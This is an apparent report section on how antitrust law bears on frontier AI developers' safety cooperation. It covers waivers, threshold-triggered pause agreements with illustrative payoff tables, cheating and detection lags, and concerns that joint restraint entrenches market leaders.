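The acts that carry the least risk under competition law mostly improve a company's knowledge of the technology. That knowledge can still lead to restraint, as when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. An outside evaluator could also announce the start and end of one company's pause without any agreement among rivals. If OpenAI saw the announcement and independently decided to wait, both companies would have held back lawfully, but neither could rely on the other to keep waiting.

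Holding back a product can also raise competition concerns. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, a security consortium, exclusive access to an early Mythos model. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that an April analysis argued this could violate section 1. Limiting a dangerous model to trusted customers is a form of restraint, but it also gives those customers an advantage over everyone left out.

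### Whether the developers need a waiver

Amodei's essay called for a narrow waiver from competition law for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and Lehane said the three companies didn't need one to work together on safety, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported.

Officials of both parties have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head that division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't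 prohibit it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers are discussing different acts. Lehane and Kanter are almost certainly right about incident reports and tests. But Amodei also wants frontier companies to agree to limit how fast they progress, and these officials did not promise to tolerate such limits. The request may also have grown since September. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

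Lawyers distinguish several remedies, which protect a company to different degrees:

- **General guidance.** Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral. New guidelines could say when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason.
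- **An answer about one plan.** A company can describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would object. This suits a standards body, which could submit its rules before it opens.
- **A statutory safe harbour.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers it only partial for agreements about pace. The statute helps companies do research together, whereas a pause would have them stop research they do separately.
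- **An exemption.** Congress could take defined safety agreements out of the antitrust laws altogether. An agency can't do this by itself.
- **A legal duty to stop.** If a statute required developers to halt at a certain level of capability, obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

An agency's guidance mainly shows what that agency will do. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, so the consumers in *Buist* could have sued despite such guidance. A safe harbour based on size might not help either. One proposal to the agencies would protect research collaborations among companies with less than 25% of the market, and the leading developers together surely have more.

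In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the anonymous views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to asking agencies to trade off competition against safety, because they have no expertise in doing so and the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel and the question, so the tally doesn't show what competition experts in general think. But the objection about expertise is a good one, and it favours a statute in which Congress itself decides how much competition to give up.

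For now, developers can probably cooperate on tests and incidents without an antitrust waiver. A binding agreement on the pace of AI development would need a statute, or at least a company willing to spend years defending the agreement in court.

### Agreements that bind only once enough rivals sign

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every AI lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab's lack of confidence that the others would follow. That is probably only part of the reason, since Amodei has said he saw little point in a pause at the time. But the letter also gave a willing lab no way to say it would pause only if enough others did.

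Treaties often solve this with a threshold. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for 55% of that group's emissions. Companies could do the same by each signing a promise to hold back that takes effect only once a set number have signed.

Take five firms and a threshold of four, with these invented payoffs:

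- If fewer than four firms hold back, a firm that races gets 2 and one that holds back gets 0.
- If exactly four hold back, each of them gets 3 and the fifth gets 5.
- If all five hold back, each gets 4.

Without an agreement, a firm that holds back risks a payoff of 0. If it signs a threshold agreement and too few others sign, everyone is free to race and it gets 2, the same as if it had never signed. The table shows a firm's expected payoffs when its four rivals decide independently and signatories keep their word.

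| Chance that each rival holds back or signs | Hold back without an agreement | Race, or refuse to sign | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| 70% | 2.20 | 2.72 | 2.89 |
| 90% | 3.50 | 3.97 | 3.60 |

Holding back without an agreement is never the best choice here. Signing is best in the first two rows, even for a firm that thinks each rival is only 30% likely to sign. Because of the threshold, a firm doesn't need to trust that its rivals will join. In the assurance game, firms keep racing because they lack that trust.

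In the bottom row, however, a firm does better by refusing. Its signature matters in only two situations. If exactly three rivals sign, its signature brings the agreement into force and raises its payoff from 2 to 3. If all four rivals sign, the agreement takes effect anyway, and signing lowers its payoff from 5 to 4. When the firm thinks each rival is more than 80% likely to sign, the second situation is more likely, so it prefers to be the one that stays out.

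A threshold of five would prevent this, because any refusal would cancel the agreement and leave everyone with 2. But it would let one firm block the other four. If each of the five is 80% likely to sign, the chance of reaching a threshold of four is 74%, compared with 33% for a threshold of five. Judging by Zuckerberg's stated views, Meta might well be the firm that refuses, and a threshold of four could still be met without it.

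The four signatories would then want to make staying out less attractive. In the example, anything that reduced the fifth firm's payoff from staying out from 5 to below 4 would give it a reason to join. Customers could buy only from signatories, or courts could apply a stricter standard to non-signatories after an accident. But the four couldn't safely agree to cut the fifth off from cloud computing or chips, because competition law is especially strict about group boycotts.

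Cheating is a separate problem, because a threshold makes sure that enough firms sign but doesn't make them comply. Suppose all five sign for 12 months and the payoffs are monthly. An honest firm earns 48 over the year. A firm that secretly races earns 5 a month until the others find out, after which they all race. What it earns from then on depends on how much of its lead survives:

| Cheat's monthly payoff after discovery | Detection lag at which cheating pays |
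|---|---|
| 2, the same as everyone else | More than 8 months |
| 3.5, because it keeps part of its lead | More than 4 months |
| 4, because it keeps most of its lead | Any lag |

METR's report on Anthropic described a finished model that had stayed unreleased for more than three months, so a four-month lag is realistic without inspections. An auditor who confirmed each month that training had stopped would deter cheating in the first two cases. In the last case, the firms would also need a penalty. With a three-month lag, a firm that cheats gains 3, so it would have no reason to cheat if it had to forfeit a deposit worth more than 3 held by the auditor, provided detection was certain.

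The agreement would also have to specify what happens when a firm leaves. If one of four signatories withdraws, the other three could be released at once, which protects them but lets any single firm end the agreement. Requiring three months' notice would make a sudden exit harder, though a firm that had been cheating would ignore the requirement.

None of the joint arrangements seems to have a threshold of this kind. A draft would be useful even if nobody signed it, because each company would have to object to particular terms instead of assuming that its rivals would refuse. But it would be a written agreement among competitors to limit output, which carries the highest antitrust risk in the earlier table, so companies would probably want a statute before signing.

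### Whether joint restraint protects the leaders

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them, who gets to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and some smaller companies have raised the same worry about an antitrust waiver.

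Leaders can benefit from shared rules in several ways. The fixed cost of compliance, which Sacks also raised, is a smaller burden for larger companies. An audit that costs $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also affects whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. 李 reports concern that the planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. A limit on pace could also preserve the existing order, because a company 14 points behind on an index would stay that far behind if every company could improve only at a certain rate.

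Supporters can answer that this depends on whom the limit covers. Suppose it applies only above 60 points on that index, and the leaders have just reached 60 and stop there. A follower at 46 that gains 2.5 points a month would catch them in under six months. Such a limit takes away the leaders' advantage, though followers might improve more slowly than in this example because they would have fewer of the leaders' releases to learn from.

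The reply is weaker for agreements about rules than for agreements about speed. Meta and many open-model developers would not be covered by the standards body's first evaluations, which would spare them the expense. But if their models become capable enough, they might have to meet standards that three competitors wrote without them.

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have stakes in Anthropic. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Alphabet's stake reduces Google's enmity towards Anthropic, because Google earns something even if Anthropic wins. This should make restraint between the two easier to sustain. It also gives a competition authority more reason to suspect that they are holding back for profit rather than safety, and it would be hard to tell which from outside.

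Clearer rules about who decides would answer much of Gomez's objection. The standards body could give smaller developers votes on its thresholds, publish its reasons, and let companies choose among several accredited auditors. Its founders have not yet decided how membership will work, so they could still make all these changes before it opens.
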